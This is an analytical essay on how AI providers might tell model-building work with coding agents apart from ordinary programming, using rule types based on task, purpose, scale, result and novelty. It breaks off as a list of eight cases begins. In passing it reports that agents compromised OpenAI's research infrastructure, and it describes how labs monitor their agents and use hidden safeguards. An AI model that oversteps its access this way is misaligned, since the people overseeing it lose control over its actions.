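# Telling AI research apart from ordinary software engineering in the use of coding agents

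## Why would anyone need to tell AI research from ordinary coding?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and works through programming tasks in several steps. Programmers use coding agents to repair websites, write payroll software and move old databases onto new machines. Companies that build AI models use the same agents to build their next models. A government or a company might want to restrict the use of agents for building models without restricting ordinary programming, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tried something similar in June 2026. Such a restriction is hard to apply because much of the work looks the same on the screen.

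AI research use means any use of a coding agent that speeds up the development of more capable AI models. This includes a good deal of plain engineering. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI research and development as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems". All other software work is ordinary coding, including building products that merely use a model. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website is doing ordinary coding, although the word "model" may appear throughout its code.

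### What a coding agent does and who can see it

A user gives a coding agent a task, such as fixing a wrong date on an invoice page. The agent's software sends the request and some of the project's files to a language model. The model returns an action, such as opening another file or running a test. The software carries out the action and sends back the result, and the model chooses the next action. This repeats until the tests pass or the agent stops without succeeding. The model usually runs in the data centre of a provider, the company that runs a model and sells or grants access to it, so every step of this loop passes through machines that the provider controls.

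The user knows the whole project, the reason for the task and what happens to the code afterwards. The provider sees only the text that goes through the model, which means the request, the files the agent opened, the commands and their output. This is enough to study use on a large scale. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, using a method meant to protect their privacy. But the provider does not see the parts of a project that the agent never opens, and it can learn the purpose of the work only if somebody states it or it is clear from the files. The provider may know even less when access is sold through a cloud reseller, which runs another company's model in its own data centres and, depending on the contract, may hold both the records and the customer's name.

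People can read only a small fraction of such records. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how the company monitors them. One automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automatic review, and about 50 of those go to a person. These figures give an idea of the volume, but they don't show whether anyone can spot AI research use, because the monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behaviour by the agents. A classifier, which automatically labels requests or sessions as allowed or restricted, would do most of the sorting.

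### Five steps in making a model

Companies build a frontier language model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, in roughly five steps.

1. **Data preparation.** Engineers gather text from the web and other sources, add text that other models wrote, and throw out duplicates and rubbish. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company lists a web crawler, deduplication and automatic classification among its tools.
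2. **Pretraining.** The model starts as a huge collection of random numbers. A training program shows it a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or fragment of a word, and adjusts the numbers slightly according to how wrong the prediction was. The program repeats this over trillions of words, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months.
3. **Post-training.** A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Engineers train it further on examples of good answers, and they let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. For a coding model many of those tasks are programming problems with automatic tests.
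4. **Evaluation.** Teams test successive versions for ability and for safety, and the scores help them decide what to try next. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, which reports such tests, runs to more than 200 pages.
5. **Serving.** Other software spreads the finished model over many chips, queues the users' requests and returns answers quickly and cheaply.

In practice the steps overlap, and a company repeats parts of them many times at small scale before it commits to a large run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the same process into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training, while research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. All five steps involve both kinds of work, and a coding agent can help with either.

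### The bargain

A state might agree to limit its own AI development, perhaps by training no model above a certain size, in return for access to good AI systems, including coding help, from another state or a company. The party that receives access is the recipient, which could also be a company or a single person under a contract. A treaty of this kind between states is so far only an idea, but the motives for it are easy to find.

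Among those who want limits, Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same in a way that outsiders could verify. It also wants assurance that nobody could use a coordinated slowdown to jump ahead in secret. For those who would accept limits, access to other developers' models matters because they would be giving up the alternative of building their own. That access can be fragile. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, and the company cut off every customer rather than try to work out which ones the order covered. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, treats the episode as a spur to governments that want their own models, and points to a British coalition that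 had just announced a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The order concerned national security and a suspected flaw in the safeguards, not AI research use. Still, a state that cannot count on somebody else's model has a reason to build one, and the bargain is meant to remove that reason.

Offering a state coding agents in return for limiting its own AI development can fail in two ways. If the agents also speed up the recipient's model building, the inducement undercuts the limit. A state could keep to its cap on size and still use the agents to clean its data better, waste less computing time and build a more capable model. If the provider blocks too much, it breaks its promise. When the agent refuses many of its programmers' requests, the recipient's government may question why it gave up its own programme. It might also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on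 private machines without a provider monitoring their use. RUSI thinks that restrictions on access could push other countries towards such models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, gives a hint of how far the help could undercut the limit. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. The questions were hypothetical, and the researchers' employer sells such agents, so I don't treat the answers as a measure of how much computing power or staff the agents could replace.

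They do suggest that a state that gave up computing power in exchange for good agents might recover a fair part of its loss.

### Two errors and three tasks

A false positive is permitted work that the provider flags as restricted. For example, an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to speed up a script that removes duplicate product descriptions. The provider's classifier flags the request because deduplicating large text files resembles preparing training data, and the engineer gets a refusal. A false negative is restricted work that the provider lets through. An engineer at a laboratory might ask why jobs on a cluster of machines keep crashing, never mention that the jobs are training a large model, and get the answer.

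Something similar to the cluster case happened inside Anthropic, with the company's approval. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and in about two hours it traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting. The company estimates that this would have taken a person two to three days. Similar faults also occur on clusters that have never been used to train a model.

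People often confuse defining a restricted use, detecting it, and acting on what the detector finds, though problems with each call for different remedies. Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks show why the first two should be kept separate. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses "false positives" only for blocked uses that the classifier was not meant to block, and says that it also blocks some harmless uses on purpose, for a wider margin of safety. The user gets the same refusal either way, but a better classifier would help only with the false positives. To allow the harmless uses it blocks on purpose, Anthropic would have to change the rule.

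A provider can respond to a flag in several ways. It can refuse the request or pass it to a less capable model, which is known as a fallback. It can weaken the answer without telling the user, which is called a hidden safeguard. It can also take no immediate action and have a person look at the account later. A mistaken flag does the user little harm if a person only glances at the account, but a great deal if the provider closes it.

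Anthropic has since set itself a rule that involves all three tasks within one company. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, the company announced on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at more capable models. Work on alignment (getting models to behave as intended), security and safety is exempt. The commentary objects that Anthropic decides which work falls on which side. That complaint is fair, though Anthropic at least knows what its own staff are working on, while a provider dealing with a foreign ministry often would not know what the ministry's staff are working on.

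### How much of the laboratories' work AI already does

This matters mainly if coding agents are useful to people who build models, and figures that the laboratories published in 2026 suggest that they are very useful. Anthropic says that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. The 80 per cent figure covers the whole codebase, so it does not show how much of the code went into making models and how much into products.

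AI also writes a large share of code outside AI laboratories. Fortune (2026) cited Microsoft's chief executive, who put his company's share at about 30 per cent in April 2025. It also cited a study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29 per cent of a sample of Python functions from the United States. A provider therefore could not identify model builders by looking for customers who let agents write their code.

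Figures on research are more directly relevant to the question. Anthropic rated its own AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint reported that 26 per cent of the work was at that level in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting month as March instead. Both reported that none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

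Anthropic reported all these numbers about itself, and it based the ratings on its own records, including Slack messages. For some time, its own risk assessment suggested the opposite. Anthropic had set a threshold for AI speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and in August it said publicly that it had not reached it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company's wording, which was that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa adds that the private version of the same report was less firm, with a central estimate just under two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher.

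That counterweight is now much weaker. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that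 they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Individual productivity is also a poor guide to the pace of progress. According to The Indian Express, staff with the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, while the models improved about twice as fast. Anthropic's researchers also had unreleased models and a very large stock of chips. A recipient with a public model and a modest cluster would probably gain less, though that is a guess.

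Agents help more with some steps of model building than with others. In OpenAI's internal measurements, agents working alone succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 25 per cent of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models and 35 per cent of those that involved launching training runs. They did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79 per cent of the time. Weather services and animation studios also watch long jobs for problems every day.

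## How much of AI research is the same work as ordinary software engineering?

Much of AI research is the same work as ordinary software engineering, and official job descriptions barely distinguish the two. O\*NET, the American database that economists use to break occupations down into tasks, has no entry for people who build language models. The nearest entry is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first task is analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which a payroll programmer also does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) criticises this entry as far too vague and proposes a finer list for AI laboratories, with more than sixty tasks in six groups. Epoch AI considered grouping the tasks by stage of model development but decided against it, partly because tasks such as writing code for experiments would appear in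 several stages.

### Nine kinds of work

The fullest first-hand descriptions of AI research work are a little old. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI about their daily work. The comparison below draws partly on their answers, but its examples from ordinary software engineering come from general knowledge of the field.

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that collects raw data, cleans it and stores it in a form that another program can use. To prepare web pages for a language model, a team strips out menus and advertisements, removes duplicates and cuts the text into the numbered fragments that the model works with. Search engines and price-comparison sites do most of this as well. But the team also has to decide how much mathematics, computer code or Chinese to include, and one way to decide is to train models on different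 mixtures and compare them. One of Owen's interviewees described doing this, and it is hard to think of a reason to do it outside model building.

Universities and weather services have for decades used cluster scheduling, which queues jobs and assigns them to free machines. One interviewee kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and looked up the scheduler's documentation to submit them, which would be familiar to any climate scientist. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips, and one broken chip may stop them all, so engineers regularly save the half-trained model and restart from the last copy. People who run long physics simulations do the same. AI work differs in the number and type of chips and in what the saved files contain. Scale matters a good deal. Owen found that people with small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those with large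 ones found it a significant challenge.

The training loop is the program that adjusts a model's numbers after each batch of examples. A web developer may never write one, but banks use them to train fraud-detection models, and quite small software companies now train their own search-ranking models. The largest language models do not fit on one chip, so their training loops also have to split the model across many chips, a problem that most machine-learning teams never face.

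Low-level GPU code runs directly on graphics chips, which perform many simple calculations at once. Games studios, oil companies with seismic data and chemists who simulate molecules all write it. A reader can't tell from the code what a routine that multiplies two tables of numbers is for. A routine for attention, the calculation by which a language model relates each word to the words before it, is easy to recognise, but a company that only wants to run a downloaded model more cheaply may need the same routine. One of Owen's interviewees worked out the hardware design of AI chips in order to write faster code for them, which few ordinary teams would find worth the trouble.

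Coding agents have become very good at speeding up code like this. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic notes that these multiples depend heavily on how slow the starting code was. The method is to time the code, rewrite the slow part and time it again, which is also how engineers speed up databases and video games.

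Experiment tracking means recording which settings gave which result. Any company that tests two versions of its website's checkout page keeps such records. An evaluation harness gives a model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. An insurer choosing between two chatbots needs one, and the harness code could be identical to an AI laboratory's. The insurer uses the scores to pick a supplier, while the laboratory uses them to decide what to train next.

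Choosing experiments is different because a researcher can hardly ask for help with it without revealing the subject. Asking which change to a neural network is worth testing, for example, requires describing the network. The same is true of scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs to predict the results of a large one. Interpreting results is partly ordinary statistics, such as plotting curves and checking whether a difference could be due to chance. But working out why a model fails half the questions on one topic, and what to change in its training, is clearly AI research.

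AI research teams and ordinary software teams both do data cleaning, storage and experiment tracking. Cluster scheduling, most training loops, most GPU code and evaluation harnesses can be identified as AI research only by knowing what the job is for or how large it is. Choosing experiments, interpreting their results, setting the data mixture and splitting very large models across chips are distinctive to AI research. Debugging is part of all nine tasks and usually resembles the task it belongs to.

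### The same bug in two companies

A request to a coding agent may reveal little about whether the work is AI research or ordinary software engineering, as an invented example shows. A team trains a model on 64 chips, with its training examples in 1,000 files of equal size. A data loader, the part of the program that reads the files and supplies the examples, assigns the files to the chips in turn, so 40 chips get 16 files each and the other 24 get 15. After every batch, the chips exchange results to keep their copies of the model identical, and no chip can continue until it has results from all the others. Near the end of the data, the 24 chips with fewer files run out and leave the training loop. The other 40 wait for results that never come, and no error message appears until a time limit expires, perhaps half an hour later.

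An engineer tells a coding agent that a job on 64 workers hangs near the end of each pass through the data, with no error in the logs, but finishes normally on one machine. The agent opens the loader and finds that the files don't divide evenly among the workers. It changes a few lines so that each worker stops after 15 files. The 40 leftover files are skipped in this pass, but reshuffling brings them back in later ones.

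A retailer's recommendation team and a team pretraining a language model could both send that request word for word. The retailer's model learns from customers' clicks and purchases to predict what they will want next. (Under the definition used here, this kind of training counts as ordinary coding.) The language model learns from text. By the time the data reach the loader, both datasets may be long lists of whole numbers, which stand for products in the retailer's data and fragments of words in the language model's. Some recommendation systems even use the same type of neural network as language models.

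The provider learns from the request alone that somebody is running a job on 64 workers, and "pass through the data" suggests machine learning. It could learn much more from the repository, the folder that holds the project's code. Column names such as "customer number" suggest a shop, and a directory of processed web pages suggests a language model. The file with the model's settings is probably the most useful. A common rule of thumb is that a language model has about 12 × L × d² adjustable numbers, where L is the number of layers and d is their width, so a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 has roughly 64 billion. But the agent can repair the loader without opening the settings file. And a company adapting a downloaded model of that size to answer its customers' letters would have the same settings as the people who first trained it.

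Only the cluster shows how many chips the team has, how long they have been running and what else the team is training on them. The agent sees a little of this if it lists the running jobs. An engineer may also remove most of the context without meaning to hide anything, because the usual advice for a stubborn bug is to reproduce it in the smallest program that still shows it. One of Owen's interviewees described starting on a single machine, with no parallel work, and then adding one complication at a time. A toy version of the loader with random numbers for data would hang in the same way as the real one.

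The value of the repair differs greatly between the retailer and a laboratory. If the fault wastes ten hours a week on the retailer's 64 chips, the fix saves 640 chip-hours a week. A laboratory could find the fault on 64 chips and then use the same few lines of code on 8,192, where ten hours of waiting would waste 81,920 chip-hours.

### What researchers do all day and what they hand over

All eight of Owen's interviewees described engineering and debugging as important and potentially very time-consuming. Six stressed that planning was vital, though from their descriptions it seemed to take little time of its own. The more senior interviewees spent less time on engineering because they managed others who did it. The interviews lasted an hour each, and four of the interviewees had experience developing large language models. Owen did not measure anyone's hours but suggested that a later study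 might do so with screen recordings.

In August 2025, Anthropic asked its own engineers and researchers how they used Claude. They used it most often to fix errors and understand existing code, both everyday work for any programmer. They reported using it in 60 per cent of their work and being 50 per cent more productive. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, the company surveyed 132 people and interviewed 53, and they could fully delegate up to 20 per cent of their tasks, mainly the tedious ones.

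A year later the share of work that involved AI was much higher. Mint reported that in more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, AI was at least doing large parts of tasks under close human direction. This figure comes from the same self-rated index as the 26 per cent of work that Claude "leads".

In September 2026 OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into Epoch AI's six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August use had grown in every group, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the total.

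OpenAI counts everybody in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure, which raises the share of engineering. It also measures how much text the agents write, although a decision that redirects months of work may fit into two sentences while routine tests run to many pages. The figures are good evidence that laboratories use agents heavily for engineering, but they don't measure how much each kind of help is worth.

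### Does help with routine engineering matter?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that a provider has little to worry about, because models may improve through a few people's good judgement about what to try, and the rest may be routine coding. Some of Owen's interviewees lean towards this view. One said that a project will fail if its topic is badly chosen. Another doubted that automating the programming would help much, because researchers who write new code themselves notice the decisions that later explain why something went wrong.

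Anthropic's tests suggest that good judgement still came largely from humans in early 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had gone off course and could have chosen a better next step. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestion from one of these models, Mythos Preview, above the human's in 64 per cent of cases. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 per cent of the time.

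Anthropic nevertheless rejects the sceptic's conclusion. It argues that ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. OpenAI similarly says that an improvement reaches a model only if the design, the tests, the infrastructure and the final training run all work. Both companies sell coding agents, so they have reason to think highly of them. But two years earlier, six of Owen's eight interviewees predicted that AI research would accelerate significantly if AI could fix bugs like the one he showed them, a timing error in GPU code.

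An episode at OpenAI in July 2026 suggests how much AI research depends on ordinary software infrastructure. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are software packages that run the same way on any machine, and ordinary web companies use them routinely. OpenAI restored the service with tighter restrictions, and the computing power going into reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Researchers presumably had no fewer ideas than before, but part of the fall may have come from OpenAI's decision to pause some of this training for two weeks in the same period.

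Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, tried to calculate how much faster coding speeds up research. The simplest version treats a researcher's output as

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else and β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, which is roughly the median of what people called reasonable when asked. Anthropic's staff were merging about eight times as much code as before. If everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

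This formula assumes that more code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. The sceptic would say that it can't, and that every project needs code and judgement in fixed proportions. Kwa shows that, in that case, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and coding became instantaneous, they could do twice as much of their other work and would need only twice as much code. Since Anthropic's code grew eightfold, either judgement is not such a strict limit or about three quarters of the code is surplus.

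Some of the extra code may well be surplus. People use agents to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of all the tasks in a project. In an earlier METR trial, developers with access to AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code for the same sort of task. Kwa takes a middle value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4. If the model also assumes that AI has less effect on high-stakes code, the gain in research output falls to a factor of between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's own best guess is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

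All these versions assume that AI helps only with code. A recipient would be in much the same position if its provider blocked every question about research strategy but allowed all programming. By Kwa's estimate, its researchers could still get well over 1.5 times as much done as they would without the agents, if the agents helped them as much as they help Anthropic's staff.

It is less certain how much this would speed up progress in the models themselves, since faster programmers are still limited by the supply of chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that sets the speed of progress equal to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. With the same chips, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, though the exponents are estimates. Three of Owen's interviewees expected a shortage of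 computing power to hold automation back, and OpenAI says that computing power may become a more important limit as others ease. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025, so it is unclear how much the agents contributed.

Human capacity is also a limit. Anthropic found that reviewing code became a bottleneck as agents wrote more of it, and its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. This gives the sceptic some support, because somebody has to choose among the ideas.

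Asking researchers how much faster they have become does not resolve the dispute. In March 2026 the median answer among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Kwa recalls a METR study in which software developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Those developers had less experience with AI, and their tools were much weaker than those of 2026.

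Engineering help may be more useful to a state trying to catch up than to Anthropic. The state's scientists can read about many of the ideas in published papers, but one of Owen's interviewees remarked that much of the work of keeping a large cluster running never gets into a paper. People usually learn that work on the job at a company that has one. A coding agent could supply much of that experience, even if its developer had found a way to make it poor at choosing experiments.

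## How could a rule define AI research use?

A retailer and an AI laboratory could send a coding agent identical requests to repair the same data loader, so a rule that restricts only one of them has to depend on something besides the request. The rule could list the tasks that count as AI research, or it could consider the purpose of the work, the size of the training run it serves, whether it makes a model measurably better, or whether its methods are new. Providers already restrict certain tasks and purposes, and legislators have used the size of training runs in laws about AI models.

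Each of these rules depends on a different fact, and the provider of a coding agent knows only some of them. It can often see the task, but the user knows the purpose, and whoever runs the computers knows the size of the training run. Nobody knows the result until the work is finished, and novelty depends on what others in the field have already done.

### By task

Anthropic gives a short list of tasks in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers target the development of frontier large language models, "for example, on building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, or ML accelerator design". Distributed training infrastructure is the software that spreads a training run over many chips, and ML accelerators are chips made for machine learning. Anthropic rewrote the passage two days after the launch, when it replaced a hidden safeguard with a visible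 one, but it kept these examples word for word. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critical essay from the day after the launch, preserves the earlier wording.

To apply a list of tasks, a provider has to know what the user is working on. The great advantage of a list is that the request and the files usually give good evidence of this. But the items on the list can be hard to interpret. The retailer in the data-loader example trains its recommendation model on 64 chips, so its loader is distributed training infrastructure in the ordinary sense of the words. Only the word "frontier" excludes the retailer, and the passage gives no test for it. To decide whether a model is at the frontier, the provider would have to know how large or capable it is, which the loader does not reveal.

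A longer list might not help. Ordinary companies also do many of the tasks in Epoch AI's inventory of laboratory work. An engineer can also break a listed task into unlisted ones. For example, building a pretraining pipeline sounds like AI research, but most of the pipeline can be built through tasks that do not, such as removing duplicate paragraphs, splitting files into equal parts and checking a download for errors.

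### By purpose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have contracts that restrict use by purpose, specifically use to compete with them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid business customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", except with its approval. Under another clause, "including" does not limit what comes before it, so a company that built a rival coding assistant on somebody else's model would break the rule without training anything.

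OpenAI's terms of use forbid people to use "Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid developers to use its services "to develop models that compete with the Services". The difference between output and services seems to matter little, because OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 defines output as whatever the services return in response to the customer's input. People often discuss these clauses in connection with distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers, but output as defined here also includes a repaired data loader or advice on which experiment to run next.

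That agreement also had an exception that the short clauses lack. Customers could use output to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they did not distribute the models or sell access to them. A shop could therefore train a model to sort its products, but it would lose the exception if it sold the model to other shops. Customers could also customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. OpenAI has since issued a newer agreement, which took effect in January 2026 according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that records changes to companies' terms.

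Providers have tried much broader wordings. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) forbade people to use its services "to develop machine learning models or related technology", which would have covered the retailer, a bank's fraud detector and many school projects. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid developing competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes this clause in a footnote and calls it absurdly broad. A lawyer might answer that the second half only illustrates the first and that a non-competing model is allowed, but a customer would have to trust that this reading is right.

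Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, a help page, narrows this down with examples. Customers may use Claude's output to train tools for semantic search (search by meaning), summarising, sorting content or spotting anomalies. They may not use it to train general-purpose chatbots or models "designed for open-ended text generation". These examples are useful, but the page is inconsistent. It first bars customers from using the services to develop any AI models without written permission, and its list of forbidden uses includes "using Outputs as training targets for models", meaning as the answers a model learns to give. Someone who trains a sentiment tool on 10,000 reviews that Claude has labelled happy or angry is using output in this way, although the page lists sentiment tools as permitted.

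Developers encounter a different category again when a classifier blocks a request and the response includes a code for the reason. One code is "frontier_llm", which Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, defines as a request that "could help with the development of competing AI models". Because the test is whether the request "could help", it doesn't matter who sends it or why. The code's name refers to frontier language models, but the guide's explanation covers any competing AI model and cites the commercial terms as the basis for the restriction. According to the guide, harmless machine learning work can also trigger this category.

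Preventing competition is also the wrong purpose for an agreement between states. A rule against competing products would miss a defence ministry that trains a powerful model for its own use, but would cover a small firm that sells a mediocre chatbot without bringing more capable AI closer. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic gives a safety reason instead. It worries about speeding up other developers whose systems may be as risky as its own but who may lack equally good safeguards. A rule based on that worry would forbid work meant to produce a more capable model, whether or not anybody sells it.

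To apply such a rule, the provider has to know what the user intends. It can ask, look for statements in the project's documents, or infer the intent from who the customer is. Even an honest answer may go out of date. A team that builds a translation model for its own staff may discover a year later that the model does many other things well and decide to develop it further. By then, the agent has already written most of the code.

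### By scale

Legislators have often used the size of the training run to decide which AI models a rule covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares several laws and bills that measure this size in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform during training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million.

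A common approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of words or word fragments in its training data. A model with 64 billion adjustable numbers would need about 26 trillion fragments to reach the European threshold. If a student trains a model with 100 million numbers on 2 billion fragments, the total is about 1.2 × 10^18 operations, roughly eight million times below it.

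The paper argues that compute is a good measure because companies can estimate it before they start, and others can monitor and verify it. But a provider of coding agents would have difficulty monitoring or verifying it, because the files an agent opens may not show the size of the run. The laboratory and the cloud company that rents out the chips know far more about that.

It is also hard to say which training run a piece of work serves. Suppose a laboratory compares two ways of arranging its training data in small experiments of 10^20 operations each, then uses the better one in a run of 10^26. If the rule counts only the experiment the agent is working on, the help is allowed. If the rule counts every run that later benefits, even the engineer may not know whether the help is allowed, because managers may not have approved the large run yet. Improving a free software library serves every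 run that uses the library.

A rule based on scale has a further weakness under the bargain described earlier. Restricting only help with runs above the agreed cap would block requests that an honest recipient would never make, while leaving agents free to improve the models below the cap. The paper makes a related point about laws that set compute thresholds. These laws use compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, but as methods improve, developers can build highly capable models below the threshold.

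### By result

Rule-makers could avoid that gap by restricting work that makes a model more capable, or cheaper to train or run. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 took a similar approach. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. The second criterion, which the final bill dropped, would have kept up with improvements in methods.

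Applying a rule about results requires a test, a starting point and a reason to credit the change to the work in question. Some results are visible within minutes. If an engineer asks an agent to speed up a GPU routine, the agent times it before and after, and the provider can read both numbers. But good tests of general ability are hard to design, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that improvements in what a model can do usually show up only after training. By then the provider has already helped, so it can use the result to decide about the next contract but not about the original request.

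What counts as a gain depends heavily on the starting point. Nearly every successful machine learning project, including the retailer's, improves on the user's own previous model. Hardly any improve on the best model in the world, so a rule that used that starting point would allow a state to climb from ten years behind to one year behind. For an agreement with a recipient, the sensible starting point is probably the recipient's best general-purpose model on the day of signing, which the recipient would have to let somebody test.

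### By novelty

A rule could leave established methods alone and restrict help with new ones. The US Toxic Substances Control Act treats chemicals this way. The Environmental Protection Agency lists the substances that companies make or have made in the United States. An unlisted substance counts as new, and nobody may manufacture it without a licence. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses the act to illustrate what it calls an epistemic definition, one that depends on what regulators already understand. Under such a definition, models would drop out of the restricted group as regulators became familiar with them.

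AI methods are harder to list than chemicals, which a regulator can look up by structure. An engineer can change a method in many small ways, and nobody has settled how large a change makes a new one. The list would also have to cover all the published work in the world. Laboratories keep some of their best methods secret, so a method may be new to the public but several years old inside a company. If a provider blocked a request because it matched one of the provider's own secret methods, the block might reveal to the user that the idea was a good one.

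The larger objection is that a state trying to catch up mostly needs known methods, and a novelty rule would let an agent help with all of them. The rule would fit an agreement meant to slow down the leaders, since they are the ones who run out of published methods to copy.

### Two proposals for states

Proposals for governments go further than the companies' contracts because they are meant to stop the development of dangerously capable AI altogether. *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes prohibiting AIs from improving AIs. This comes close to restricting AI research use as defined here, because it depends on the tool as well as the result. The prohibition could cover a coding agent that repairs a data loader, but not an engineer who makes the same repair by hand. However, the phrase alone does not specify how direct the improvement has to be. The agent's repair saves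 the laboratory many hours of computing and so improves its next model, and it does the same for the retailer.

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement that limits the scale of AI training and has a separate article on restricted research. The article covers research that a limit on training size would miss, whether a person or an agent does it. A government could enforce such a rule by inspecting laboratories and funding bodies, which know what a project is about, but a provider of coding agents trying to enforce it would see only requests and files.

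### Eight cases

The differences are easier to see in examples. The comparison below uses a plain version of each rule:

- **Task:** the work is on a pretraining pipeline, distributed training infrastructure or accelerator design, at any size.
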